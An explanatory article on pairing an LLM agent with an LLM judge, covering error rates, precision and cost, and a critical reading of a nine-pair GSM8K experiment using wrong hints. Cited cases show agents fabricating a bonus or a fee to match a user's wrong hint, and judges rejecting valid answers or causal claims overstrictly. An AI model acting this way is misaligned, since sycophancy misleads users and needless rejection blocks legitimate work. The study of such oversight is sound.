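# Agent and judge pairings for checking model outputs: how the judge's capability affects strictness and throughput

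## How an agent and a judge work together, and how strictness and throughput are measured

Large language models sometimes make mistakes when they answer questions, write programs or prove theorems. A common safeguard is to have one model, the agent, produce an answer and a second, the judge, accept or reject it. Papers also call the agent the generator or solver and the judge the verifier, and many call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance review among the jobs that such pairs now do.

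Building an agent and judge pair means choosing a model for each role. Models can be roughly ranked into capability tiers (weak, medium and frontier) by how well they solve the tasks themselves. A weak judge can check a frontier agent, a frontier judge can check a weak agent, or one model can fill both roles. The choice affects how many wrong answers the judge accepts, how many right answers it rejects, and how much each accepted answer costs. Researchers have measured these effects in controlled experiments, including one that tested nine pairings of weak, medium and frontier models on school mathematics.

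### The basic loop

The agent receives a task and writes an answer. The judge receives both, usually writes out some reasoning, and then gives a verdict. If the judge accepts the answer, the loop ends. If the judge rejects it, the system can ask the agent to try again, drop the task, or hand it to a person.

People can also review what the judge accepts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematical proofs in a setting where every accepted candidate goes to a human expert. The judge's job is to spare the expert from reading bad proofs without rejecting the rare good one.

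A rejection helps only if the next step repairs the error, and often it does not. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, a deviation was flagged but the response did not remove the error. The sample excludes successful repairs by design because it contains only failed runs.

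An agent and a judge can work together in several ways. With filtering, the agent produces many answers and the system keeps those the judge accepts. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers per problem and measured the share of accepted answers that were correct. A sequential version draws one answer at a time and stops when the judge accepts one.

In retrying with a critique, also called iterative refinement, the agent uses the judge's objections to revise its answer. The outcome then depends on whether the judge notices an error and how well it explains the error.

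In best-of-N selection, the judge scores each of N answers and the system submits the one with the highest score. No minimum score is required, so only the ranking matters. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared this method with accept-or-reject judging on stored answers from Llama-3.1-70B, an agent from 2024, and found that the better method depended on the task. On competition mathematics, picking the answer with the highest combined score from a pool of judges gave 86–93% correct submissions, against about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On graduate-level science questions, the same method gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. Best-of-N selection fails when the highest-scored answer is wrong, which happened often on the science questions.

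### Judging with and without the correct answer

Some judges have access to the correct answer. In the standard protocol, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. Recent models do this well. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten reasoning models 600 answers to very hard exam questions, each with the verified solution, and the models judged them correctly 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers settled most of the labels by majority vote among the same judges.

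Reference-free judging is judging without access to the correct answer. This is the normal case in deployment, because an operator who already had the answer would have little need for an agent. The judge has to find errors itself, so its own ability at the task matters. One technique is to have the judge solve the problem first and then compare its answer with the agent's. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this greatly improved error detection when the judge solved the problem correctly. But when the judge was confident in a wrong answer, it used that answer as the reference and marked down agents that were right.

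### Error rates, precision and cost

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Rejecting a correct answer is a false rejection, and accepting a wrong one is a false acceptance. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It is what the user experiences, and it depends on both the agent and the judge.

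Let the agent be right with probability p. An accepted answer is either a correct one that the judge recognised, with probability p·TPR, or a wrong one that it missed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − TNR). The acceptance rate a is the sum of the two:

a = p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)

precision = p·TPR / a

If every attempt is independent of the last and has the same chance a of acceptance, the system needs 1/a attempts on average before one gets through. Each attempt pays for one agent call and one judge call, so

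cost per accepted answer = (agent cost + judge cost) / a

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for chains of dependent steps. Throughput is the number of accepted answers per unit of compute, money or time, the inverse of the amount used per accepted answer.

In a hypothetical example, an agent with p = 0.6 is paired with each of two judges. The first judge is lenient, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.5, and each check uses the equivalent of 0.1 agent calls. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 57 of the 60 correct ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. So 74% of the 77 accepted answers are correct, and each accepted answer takes 1.1 / 0.77 = 1.43 agent calls. The second judge is strict, with a TPR of 0.75 and a TNR of 0.9, and each check uses the equivalent of one agent call. It accepts 45 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, which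 raises precision to 92%, but each accepted answer now takes 2 / 0.49 = 4.08 agent calls.

That near-tripling happens because the strict judge rejects more answers and uses more compute per check. If it used as little compute as the lenient judge, the extra rejections alone would raise the compute per accepted answer from 1.43 to 2.24 agent calls. The strict judge's greater compute use accounts for the rest. It is realistic to assume that a judge uses as much compute as the agent. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra do a yes-or-no check on a chain of arithmetic steps that the same model was solving, and found that the check used 0.874 times as much compute as a solving call.

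The invented error rates are plausible too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of judges used in training, cites a language-model judge on competition mathematics with a TPR of about 84% and a TNR of 66%, and a specialised scoring model with a TPR of 61% and a TNR of 98%. For an agent with p = 0.6, precision would be 79% with the language-model judge and 98% with the scoring model. The scoring model's rates come from tests with artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to catch than an agent's own mistakes.

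*Odds Law* (2026) describes a judge's acceptance as multiplying the odds that an answer is correct, p / (1 − p), by TPR / (1 − TNR). In the example, the agent starts at odds of 1.5. Acceptance by the lenient judge multiplies them by 1.9, and acceptance by the strict judge multiplies them by 7.5. A judge with a factor of 1 accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so it doesn't change precision, however many answers it rejects. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the rise in precision over the agent's unaided accuracy "verifier gain". Here it is 14 points with the lenient judge and 32 with the strict one.

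The judge's strictness matters more when the agent is weaker. At p = 0.02, as in a search for a proof where few attempts succeed, the lenient judge would pass about 27 candidates for every valid one, and the strict judge between 7 and 8. Nie and colleagues' formula, one divided by precision, gives these figures as the number of proofs an expert must read to find a valid one. At p = 0.6 the figures are 1.35 and 1.09, so the strict judge saves the expert little reading.

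### Limits on retries and dependent attempts

Precision measures only how often accepted answers are correct, and the formulas above assume unlimited retries, whereas real systems limit the number of attempts. Iyengar gives the chance that a task ends with a correct accepted answer within N attempts as precision × (1 − (1 − a)^N). In the worked example, with one attempt, the strict judge delivers a correct answer on 45% of tasks and the lenient judge on 57%, compared with 60% for the agent without a judge. With two attempts, the lenient judge is still slightly better, at 70% against 68%. With three, the strict judge is better, at 80% against 73%.

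On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through a judge cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt, which is why an agent paired with a strict judge needs more than one attempt.

Independence is the less realistic assumption. Suppose the agent's 60% accuracy comes from solving six tasks in ten every time and the other four never. On those four, the loop ends only when the judge wrongly accepts an answer. With unlimited retries, every task eventually yields an accepted answer, and 60% of those answers are correct, the same as without the judge. With the strict judge, the loop would also make an average of 9.6 agent calls per accepted answer, most of them on tasks the agent cannot do.

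Actual agents fall in between. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solved problems in Iyengar's mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If it had a 27% chance on every problem, ten independent tries would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The rates measured for each problem give an expected 61% instead, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Judges repeat their mistakes as well. In the same study, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking the same judge again or asking a different one often brings the same verdict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checking programs that language models write for agent tasks. It finds that 88–96% of all false rejections come from programs that reject every submission to their task, so retrying cannot get a correct answer past them.

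The compute used per attempt also varies. Wrong answers ran longer than correct ones in every workload that *Give Up to Get More* (2026) examined, so failed attempts use more compute than successful ones. The formulas are best treated as a first estimate that is optimistic about retries on hard tasks.

### Strictness and discrimination

The strict judge in the example differs from the lenient one in both strictness, which is how readily a judge rejects answers, and discrimination, which is how well it tells correct answers from wrong ones. If a judge only becomes stricter, it rejects more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so its TNR rises and its TPR falls. A judge with better discrimination can raise one rate without lowering the other.

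Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, puts a number on each. It treats the judge as forming an impression of how sound an answer looks and accepting whatever lies above a threshold. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the typical impression of a correct answer and that of a wrong one, in units of their spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With acceptance of a correct answer as the "hit", the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) become

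d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher c means a stricter judge. The cheap judge in the example has d′ = 1.64 and c = −0.82; the costly one has d′ = 1.96 and c = 0.30. The costly judge discriminates somewhat better and is far stricter.

An alternative is to keep the cheap judge and make it stricter. The numbers below assume that its threshold can change while d′ stays the same.

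| Judge | Setting | TPR | TNR | Precision | Cost per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | lenient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 74% | 1.43 |
| Cheap | strict | 0.75 | 0.83 | 87% | 2.13 |
| Costly | lenient | 0.95 | 0.62 | 79% | 2.77 |
| Costly | strict | 0.75 | 0.90 | 92% | 4.08 |

Most of the increase in precision from 74% to 92% comes from strictness, which the cheaper judge could have supplied. At the same TPR, the more expensive judge adds about five points of precision and nearly doubles the price, which is worth it for some uses. A reader who compares only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute all eighteen points to the larger model.

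Operators can move the threshold fairly freely by changing the judge's instructions. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges longer and more detailed instructions, the share of errors that were false acceptances fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy hardly changed. Looser wording has the opposite effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a more lenient rubric flipped between 32% and 70% of four judges' verdicts on whether content was safe, nearly all of them towards "safe".

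The separation between criterion and sensitivity (d′) is only approximate. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that reordering the answer options moved language models' criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. Sensitivity shifted detectably in 28 of 72 comparisons, but in no consistent direction.

Chen and colleagues show that accuracy alone can make a stricter judge look like a less capable one. They had five models judge restaurant recommendations and varied only the account of the agent's checking that came with each one. As that account grew more elaborate, the judges' accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because they rejected more of the correct recommendations, 60% instead of 39%. They still caught nearly every planted error, and their discrimination, measured by d′, did not fall (it went from 2.42 to 2.68). A judge that has only become stricter needs a different threshold rather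 than a stronger model, which is the remedy for poor discrimination.

Telling a judge to be strict has unpredictable effects, particularly with small models. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, tested a prompt that asked for more critical checking of mathematical solutions, and counted a rejection as right only if the judge located the first wrong step. On one of their four problem sets, the prompt made Qwen3-1.7B harsher, with TPR falling from 84.2% to 58.4% while TNR rose only from 14.5% to 18.0%. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on both measures on the same problems, with TNR rising from 58.4% to 66.8% and TPR from 83.0% to 85.0%.

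High precision also doesn't prove that a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), 97.3% of the answers that a small Gemini judge passed were correct, but so were 90.7% of the answers it did not pass, so nearly all the accuracy came from the agent.

The agent can also change how strict a judge appears. Iyengar ran the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model past 19 scoring models, each with a fixed threshold. For 16 of the 19, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each agent so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the pattern held for only 9 of the 19, no better than chance. The scoring models had rated the larger model's answers more highly, right or wrong, which made it look better at fooling them. A threshold tuned on one agent's answers therefore needs rechecking when the agent changes,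 before anyone concludes that the judge is too weak.

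## Nine pairings of weak, medium and frontier models on school mathematics

*T3* (Chang, 2026) reports an experiment that used three models as both agent and judge, in all nine pairings, so that the agent's effect can be separated from the judge's. GPT-3.5 represented weak models, GPT-4o medium ones and GPT-5.1 the frontier. The model calls date from 2025 and January 2026. Stronger models have since overtaken all three, so "frontier" here means the frontier of late 2025.

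The tasks were school word problems from GSM8K, each with a wrong hint. A supposed user claimed to have worked out the answer, gave a wrong number and sounded fairly sure of it. The experiment measured accuracy, the share of problems with a correct final answer. It also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's mistaken view, through hint adoption, the share of problems where the final answer matched the wrong hint. Chang used two sets of problems, the 100 with the longest worked solutions and a broader, easier sample of 500.

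### The retry loop

All nine pairs followed the same procedure, which Chang calls Recursive Causal Audit (RCA). An earlier paper on the experiment, from January 2026, used the name Regulated Causal Anchoring. RCA is a form of retrying with a critique:

1. The agent writes out its reasoning and a final answer.
2. The judge returns a pass or a fail, with a short critique.
3. After a fail, the system shows the agent its failed attempt and the critique. It also changes the agent's instructions. On the first try they describe a helpful, professional reasoner, and on later tries a highly sceptical one who must ignore all hints from the user.
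4. After repeated fails, the system demands a more structured answer, moving from a bare result to step-by-step reasoning and then to program code.
5. The loop ends at the first pass or after five tries. If no attempt has passed, the system falls back on the best earlier one.

Chang models this escalation on a PID controller, a device that keeps temperatures and pressures steady in industrial plants. The escalation depends on the latest failure, the number of failures so far and the changes from one try to the next.

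The judge is supposed to check whether the final answer follows from the agent's own reasoning, so it doesn't need to know the correct answer. In one example, GPT-5.1 had to count the integers whose square is below 50. It correctly counted 15, wrote that the user's hint of 7 was wrong, and then answered 7. The judge pointed out the contradiction, and the agent answered 15 on its second attempt.

A consistency check of this kind misses wrong answers that follow correctly from an early mistake. Other cases depend on how closely the judge reads. On a problem about children writing stories, GPT-5.1 calculated the right total of 360, then invented a 10% bonus to reach the hinted answer of 396. The reasoning leads to that answer, so a judge would have to notice that the problem mentions no bonus. A more capable judge could plausibly catch more of these cases.

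### Results for the nine pairs

On the 100 hard problems, each cell gives accuracy and then hint adoption:

| Agent | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58% / 0% | 61% / 0% | 56% / 0% |
| GPT-4o | 81% / 0% | 83% / 0% | 74% / 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87% / 3% | 84% / 4% | 79% / 4% |

For comparison, Chang ran two of the agents on these problems without a judge, with instructions to reason step by step and prefer their own checked result to the hint. GPT-3.5 reached 43% and never adopted the hint. GPT-5.1 reached 76% and adopted it on 8% of the problems.

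For the 500 easier problems, the third figure in each cell is the average number of tokens per problem, including retries. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.0% / 24.4% / 3,071 | 62.4% / 32.0% / 2,531 | 61.2% / 28.5% / 2,410 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% / 1.2% / 2,223 | 94.6% / 0.4% / 1,529 | 94.8% / 0.2% / 1,480 |
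| GPT-5.1 | 96.0% / 0.4% / 1,404 | 95.4% / 0.2% / 1,685 | 95.6% / 0.4% / 990 |

GPT-3.5 often adopted the hint on the easier problems but never on the hard ones. According to Chang, this is because a model needs some ability to build a plausible path from its own working to the hinted number. On hard problems, GPT-3.5's working went wrong and it reached a number that was neither the correct answer nor the hinted one. Its 0% adoption rate there therefore doesn't show robustness, and hint adoption is a poor measure of safety for an agent that is often wrong anyway.

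### Three regimes and the advice drawn from them

Chang sorts the nine pairs into three regimes. In the first, a strong judge rejects valid but complex reasoning, which lowers accuracy. The main evidence is that GPT-5.1 scored 79% with itself as judge and 87% with GPT-3.5 as judge. Chang now calls this loss the "safety premium", though it was called the "paranoia tax" in the January paper.

The second regime is a stable middle, with GPT-4o as the agent. The January paper reported more than 80% accuracy and no hint adoption under every judge. That was wrong for GPT-5.1 as judge, where accuracy was 74% and hint adoption was 1%, and Chang later noted this exception. The third regime is "entropy", with GPT-3.5 as the agent. Its accuracy on the hard problems stays between 56% and 61% whichever model judges it.

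The January paper illustrates the paranoia tax with a problem about the area of a triangle with base 12 and height 8. GPT-5.1 as agent correctly answered 48 and showed the formula. GPT-5.1 as judge failed the answer because the agent had not verified that the formula applies to this type of triangle and had not mentioned units. The agent's justifications grew longer, and the judge accepted 48 after three attempts. The exchange took 1,847 tokens instead of 200.

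The January paper bases its deployment advice on these regimes. It recommends GPT-5.1 in both roles for high-stakes work, although this pairing uses more tokens and produces more false rejections. It recommends GPT-5.1 as agent with GPT-3.5 as judge for throughput, and GPT-4o in both roles as a balanced choice.

The tables don't support the first two recommendations. GPT-5.1 adopted the hint about as often with itself as judge as with GPT-3.5 (4% and 3% on the hard problems, 0.4% with either judge on the easier ones), so the pair recommended for safety was no safer on this measure. That pair also used the fewest tokens of the nine. The case for using GPT-4o in both roles combines accuracy on the hard problems with a token count from the easier ones.

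### Does the frontier judge reject too many correct answers?

The difference between 79% and 87% amounts to eight problems out of 100. If the two runs count as independent samples, the difference divided by its standard error is

z = (0.87 − 0.79) / √(2 × 0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 1.5

where 0.83 is the average of the two accuracies. Researchers usually want a z of at least 1.96 before they call a difference significant. Two equally good judges would produce a gap this large about 13% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from an 18-point disadvantage for the frontier judge to a 2-point advantage. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, each pair would need

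n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.79 × 0.21 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.08² ≈ 340 problems.

Both pairs worked on the same 100 problems, so comparing them problem by problem would be more sensitive than comparing totals, but the totals don't show how often the pairs disagreed. If they disagreed on 12 problems, with 10 favouring the weak judge and 2 the frontier judge, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.04. With the same totals but 14 disagreements, it would give 0.06. Each result also comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

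Chang's reading has some support. On the hard problems, the frontier judge produced the lowest accuracy with all three agents, averaging 69.7% against 75.7% for the other two judges. The pooled difference has a z of about 2.0, which is borderline significant, and the test deserves less weight because it was chosen after seeing the results.

The larger set provides little support for the idea. On its 500 problems, GPT-5.1 solved 478 with itself as judge and 480 with GPT-3.5 as judge. With GPT-4o as the agent, accuracy was highest with the frontier judge of the three. Accuracy near the ceiling leaves less room for differences, and judges may recognise correct answers less reliably on hard problems. A penalty confined to hard problems therefore remains possible, but 100 problems are too few to establish it.

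Final accuracy also doesn't measure false rejections. In a retry loop, a false rejection lowers accuracy only if the agent then abandons its correct answer. In the triangle example the agent kept its answer, so the false rejection used extra tokens but didn't lower accuracy. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), one model criticised other models' answers to GSM8K problems with wrong hints, and the agents gave up only about 2% of their correct answers after a critique. At that rate, even rejecting every correct answer four times would lose only about 8% of them. Agents may well give up correct answers more often on harder problems, but over-rejection would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap.

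In a separate test, Chang gave GPT-5.1 correct hints, and RCA accepted 88% of them. The remaining 12% is the one figure in the experiment that looks like a false rejection rate. Chang reports no such figure for a weaker judge, so the 12% can't show that a frontier judge rejects more, although the January paper treats it as a drawback of using one. After most of these rejections, the agent worked out the answer again, which mainly added tokens.

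Another part of Chang's study measures strictness more directly. Several models had to accept or reject claims about cause and effect, including 50 valid ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 each accepted 90% of the valid claims and rejected all of the invalid ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, accepted only 40% of the valid claims. It rejected the claim that striking a match caused it to light because oxygen was also necessary. Excessive strictness in this test depended on the particular model and did not increase with capability. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues' stricter prompt also made the smaller judge harsher on correct solutions, but not the larger one.

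### Retries, tokens and prices

With each of the three agents, the pair used fewer tokens per problem under the frontier judge than under the weak one: 990 versus 1,404 with GPT-5.1, 1,480 versus 2,223 with GPT-4o, and 2,410 versus 3,071 with GPT-3.5. This suggests that the January paper is wrong to attribute more retries to the frontier judge.

Either extra retries or longer critiques under the weak judge would explain this. Counts of retries and of rejected correct answers would show which explanation is right, but the tables don't include them.

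Dividing tokens by accuracy gives a rough measure of throughput. GPT-5.1 used about 1,040 tokens per correct answer when it judged itself and about 1,460 when GPT-3.5 was the judge. GPT-3.5 judging itself used about 4,720.

Token totals alone don't determine cost, however, because prices differ greatly between models. Chang and Geng put GPT-5.2 at about 17 times the cost of GPT-4o. An operator who replaces a GPT-5.1 judge with GPT-3.5 pays for more tokens, but some of them are much cheaper. If GPT-3.5's tokens were free, the mixed pair would cost less once those tokens made up 30% of its total. At realistic prices, the share would have to be slightly higher. The tables give only a combined total for each agent and judge, so they can't show which pair costs less.

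### How the wording of a critique changes the outcome

Two judges with identical error rates can still produce different results if the agent reacts differently to their critiques. Chang asked models whether a piece of causal reasoning was valid or flawed, then told them, without giving a reason and whatever they had answered, that they might be wrong and should think again. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct verdicts, GPT-4-Turbo 37.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.2%.

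GPT-3.5 reversed 20.7% of its correct verdicts and all of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 61.8% to 87.2%. Much of that gain comes from the format, because when only two verdicts are possible, reversing a wrong one always gives the right one. In mathematics, the model could just as easily change a wrong answer to another wrong number.

Chang and Geng compared a polite critic with a stern one. In both cases the critic had no access to the correct answer and was meant to check only whether the reasoning supported the conclusion. Six agents each worked on 500 GSM8K problems with wrong hints, which makes about 3,000 trials for each tone:

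| Tone on mathematics | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 88 | 49 |
| Stern | 32 | 46 |

The polite critic did more harm than good. The stern critic repaired about as many errors as the polite one and lost far fewer correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models that the polite tone misled most. When asked how far a house purchase went over budget, it correctly answered $9,500. The polite critic praised the calculation and asked whether the hint of $11,403 might point to a missing setup fee. Claude then invented a setup fee and changed its answer. The critic repeated the wrong hint in this case, so its tone was not the only thing that had changed.

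The size of the benefit is uncertain. By the counts above, the stern critic improved accuracy by a net 14 answers in about 3,000, or half a percentage point. Chang and Geng also report accuracy before and after the critique, and those figures show gains of 2.6 to 6.4 points for the six agents, equivalent to 124 answers. The two sets of figures can't both describe the same runs, but both show that the stern tone worked better on mathematics.

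On questions about cause and effect, the stern tone lost its advantage. Chang and Geng compared 1,130 answers under each tone. The stern critic repaired 188 wrong answers and the polite one 154, but the stern critic also lost 149 correct answers, compared with 100 for the polite one. The difference between the net gains, 39 and 54, could be due to chance, but the increase in lost answers is too large for that. GPT-3.5 had the worst results. The share of correct answers it abandoned was 14.8 points higher under the stern tone than under the polite one, and it repaired no more of its errors.

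Chang and Geng suggest that a firm tone helps in mathematics because it gives the agent grounds to overrule the user. On causal questions, they suggest, the agent can't check its answer as easily and takes the firm tone as evidence of a mistake. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it. A more capable judge may also write in a different tone, so a change in accuracy between judges could come from either capability or tone.

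The choice of judge also affects whether critiques seem to work. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 mark the same five agents' responses to causal questions. The critiques repaired 93 more answers than they spoiled according to GPT-4o, but spoiled 32 more than they repaired according to GPT-5.2. Chang and Geng conclude that weaker judges give false assurance. GPT-5.2 may well be the better marker, but the disagreement between the two models doesn't prove which is right.

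### Two problems with the reported runs

It is unclear whether the judges in the nine-pair experiment knew the correct answers. The main text of the January paper describes RCA as working without them, but the appendix prints a judge prompt that includes the correct answer and has the judge check whether the agent's final answer matches it. The only restriction is that the judge must not reveal the answer. Chang's later paper prints a different prompt, in which the judge is told that it does not know the correct labels. Yet both papers report the same results for the nine pairs, to the decimal, so the results can't come from two separate runs with different prompts. The later prompt also seems to be written for causal questions and may never have been used for the mathematics.

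The examples in the January paper suggest that the judges weren't given the correct answers. A judge that had the correct answer to the triangle problem, 48, would have had little reason to fail the solution. In another example, GPT-3.5 as agent calculated a probability of 46% when the correct answer was 24%, and GPT-3.5 as judge passed it, remarking that the logic followed the steps. It would be strange for a judge to pass that solution if it had the correct answer.

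The question matters because judges that have the correct answer make few errors, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test showed. If the January prompt produced the tables, they are weak evidence of how a judge's capability affects its strictness when it has no reference answer. They would mostly measure how well each agent corrects its mistakes when a judge that knows the answer tells it to try again.

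The second problem is a mismatch within the results for the 500 easier problems. Chang lists RCA with a single model separately from the nine pairs. One would expect a single model to perform like a pair that uses the same model in both roles, but it doesn't (each cell gives accuracy and then hint adoption):

| Model | Listed as single-model RCA | Listed as agent and judge pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.0% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 24.4% |
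| GPT-4o | 83.5% / 0.0% | 94.6% / 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% / 0.0% | 95.6% / 0.4% |

Chance can't explain differences of this size on 500 problems. For GPT-3.5, the two rows even support opposite conclusions about whether RCA stops the model from adopting hints. The January paper claims that RCA stops this for every model, but the pairs with GPT-3.5 as agent contradict that.

The single-model figures may come from a different run. Accuracies of 90.5% and 83.5% are impossible on 500 problems, because they would mean 452.5 and 417.5 correct answers. All three single-model accuracies would fit a run of 200 problems. Differences of a few points between pairs are not very reliable until someone reruns the experiment with one documented prompt and one set of problems.

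### Weak agents under stronger judges

Changing the agent had the largest effect in the tables. With GPT-3.5 as judge, replacing a GPT-3.5 agent with GPT-4o raised accuracy from 58% to 81% on the hard problems and from 65.0% to 94.2% on the easier ones. Keeping the GPT-3.5 agent and replacing its judge with GPT-5.1 lowered accuracy slightly, to 56% on the hard problems and 61.2% on the easier ones. The doubts about the judge's prompt do not undermine this contrast. If the judges did have the correct answers, the weak agent often failed to reach them even with five tries and a judge that could detect every wrong answer.

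A weak agent can still gain from the loop. On the hard problems, GPT-3.5 scored 43% without a judge and between 56% and 61% with one. It gained about as much from the weakest judge as from the strongest, though, and Chang did not test whether the critiques, the sceptical instructions or the more structured answers were responsible.

GPT-3.5's absolute score is also doubtful. Chang and Geng report 83.6% for the same model on 500 problems with wrong hints and no judge, well above its score with any judge in the nine-pair experiment. When Chang had GPT-3.5 answer immediately, without reasoning, it scored 20.5%. Differences in prompting can evidently affect scores more than the choice of judge does.

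Better judges probably help weak agents so little because the agent must still correct the errors the judge finds. The critic in Chang and Geng's causal tests did more than most critics would, since it named the type of mistake and had the agent draw a diagram of causes and effects before answering again. It detected 77% to 91% of the errors, but about half of those remained after revision, and that share was similar for all five agents, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another 51 cases, none of the five could correct its answer under any form of critique. Some of those agents had written orderly reasoning that led to the wrong conclusion, so a judge that checks only for consistency would find no error.

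## Fifteen agents checked by fifteen judges

The nine-pair experiment recorded final accuracy, which shows only indirectly how often a judge rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues measured both rates directly in *Variation in Verification*. Fifteen models each served as agent and as judge, giving 225 pairings. The agent answered once, without retries, the judge gave a verdict, and the researchers compared the verdict with the known answer.

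Fourteen of the models are open, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The fifteenth is GPT-4o. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and even the best would count as weak today.

### Problems, answers and verdicts

The problems came from 12 benchmarks. There were 2,347 in mathematics, from school word problems to competition questions, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and the share of correct answers is its pass rate on that problem. The difficulty of a problem x is the average pass rate of all 15 models:

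d(x) = (p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p₁₅(x)) / 15

A high d means an easy problem. The models solve a problem 80% of the time when d = 0.8 and 20% of the time when d = 0.2.

For the main tests, each judge saw eight of the 64 answers, four correct and four wrong where the pool allowed it. The judge had no access to the correct answer. It wrote an explanation and then a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

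In a second set of tests, the judge filtered all 64 answers, and the researchers calculated verifier gain. They worked out precision for each problem and then averaged over problems, so a problem with 2 accepted answers counts as much as one with 60. If the judge rejected all 64, the score was the agent's accuracy without a judge. This measure ignores throughput, so a judge can reject most of the correct answers without losing any gain.

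### Hard problems and false rejections

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The true positive rate rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest in all three subject areas and across model families. The true negative rate showed no consistent trend.

The judges' explanations suggest this happened because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, although the standard prompt didn't ask them to. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, which made correct answers look like mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five differently coloured balls into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest agents, correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o as judge calculated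 1/5 and rejected the answer.

To find out how common this was, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's explanations alongside the correct answers. On hard problems, it found a solving mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections. The rest either had a different cause or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

A simple model shows why such mistakes lower TPR and hardly affect TNR. Suppose a judge solves the problem correctly with probability q and accepts only answers that match its own. Then

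TPR = q

TNR = 1 − (1 − q)m

where m is the chance that the judge, when it is wrong, gives the same wrong answer as the agent. If the answer can be any number, m is usually small. TNR then stays close to 1 even for a judge that can rarely solve the problem, because that judge rejects nearly everything.

Multiple-choice questions make accidental matches more likely. With three options, a judge that always answers wrongly will give the same answer as a wrong agent about half the time. Its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 0.5, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why judges scored below 0.5 on the hardest reasoning questions, many of which offer only three or four options. In the simple model, the judge beats a coin toss only if it solves the problems more often than random guessing would.

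These results partly support Chang's idea that judges reject too many correct answers on hard problems, but they give no reason to expect this mainly from frontier judges. A judge that solves more of the problems should make fewer of these false rejections.

### Strong agents and false acceptances

The agent's capability mainly affected TNR. To compare agents fairly, Zhou and colleagues calculated TNR only on problems where every agent had given at least one wrong answer, and TPR only on problems where every agent had given at least one correct one. TPR was mostly above 0.7 and rose towards 1 as agents got stronger, while TNR fell steeply. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers in mathematics but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's.

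If the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from both agents, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-32B it multiplies them by only 1.1, so acceptance is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

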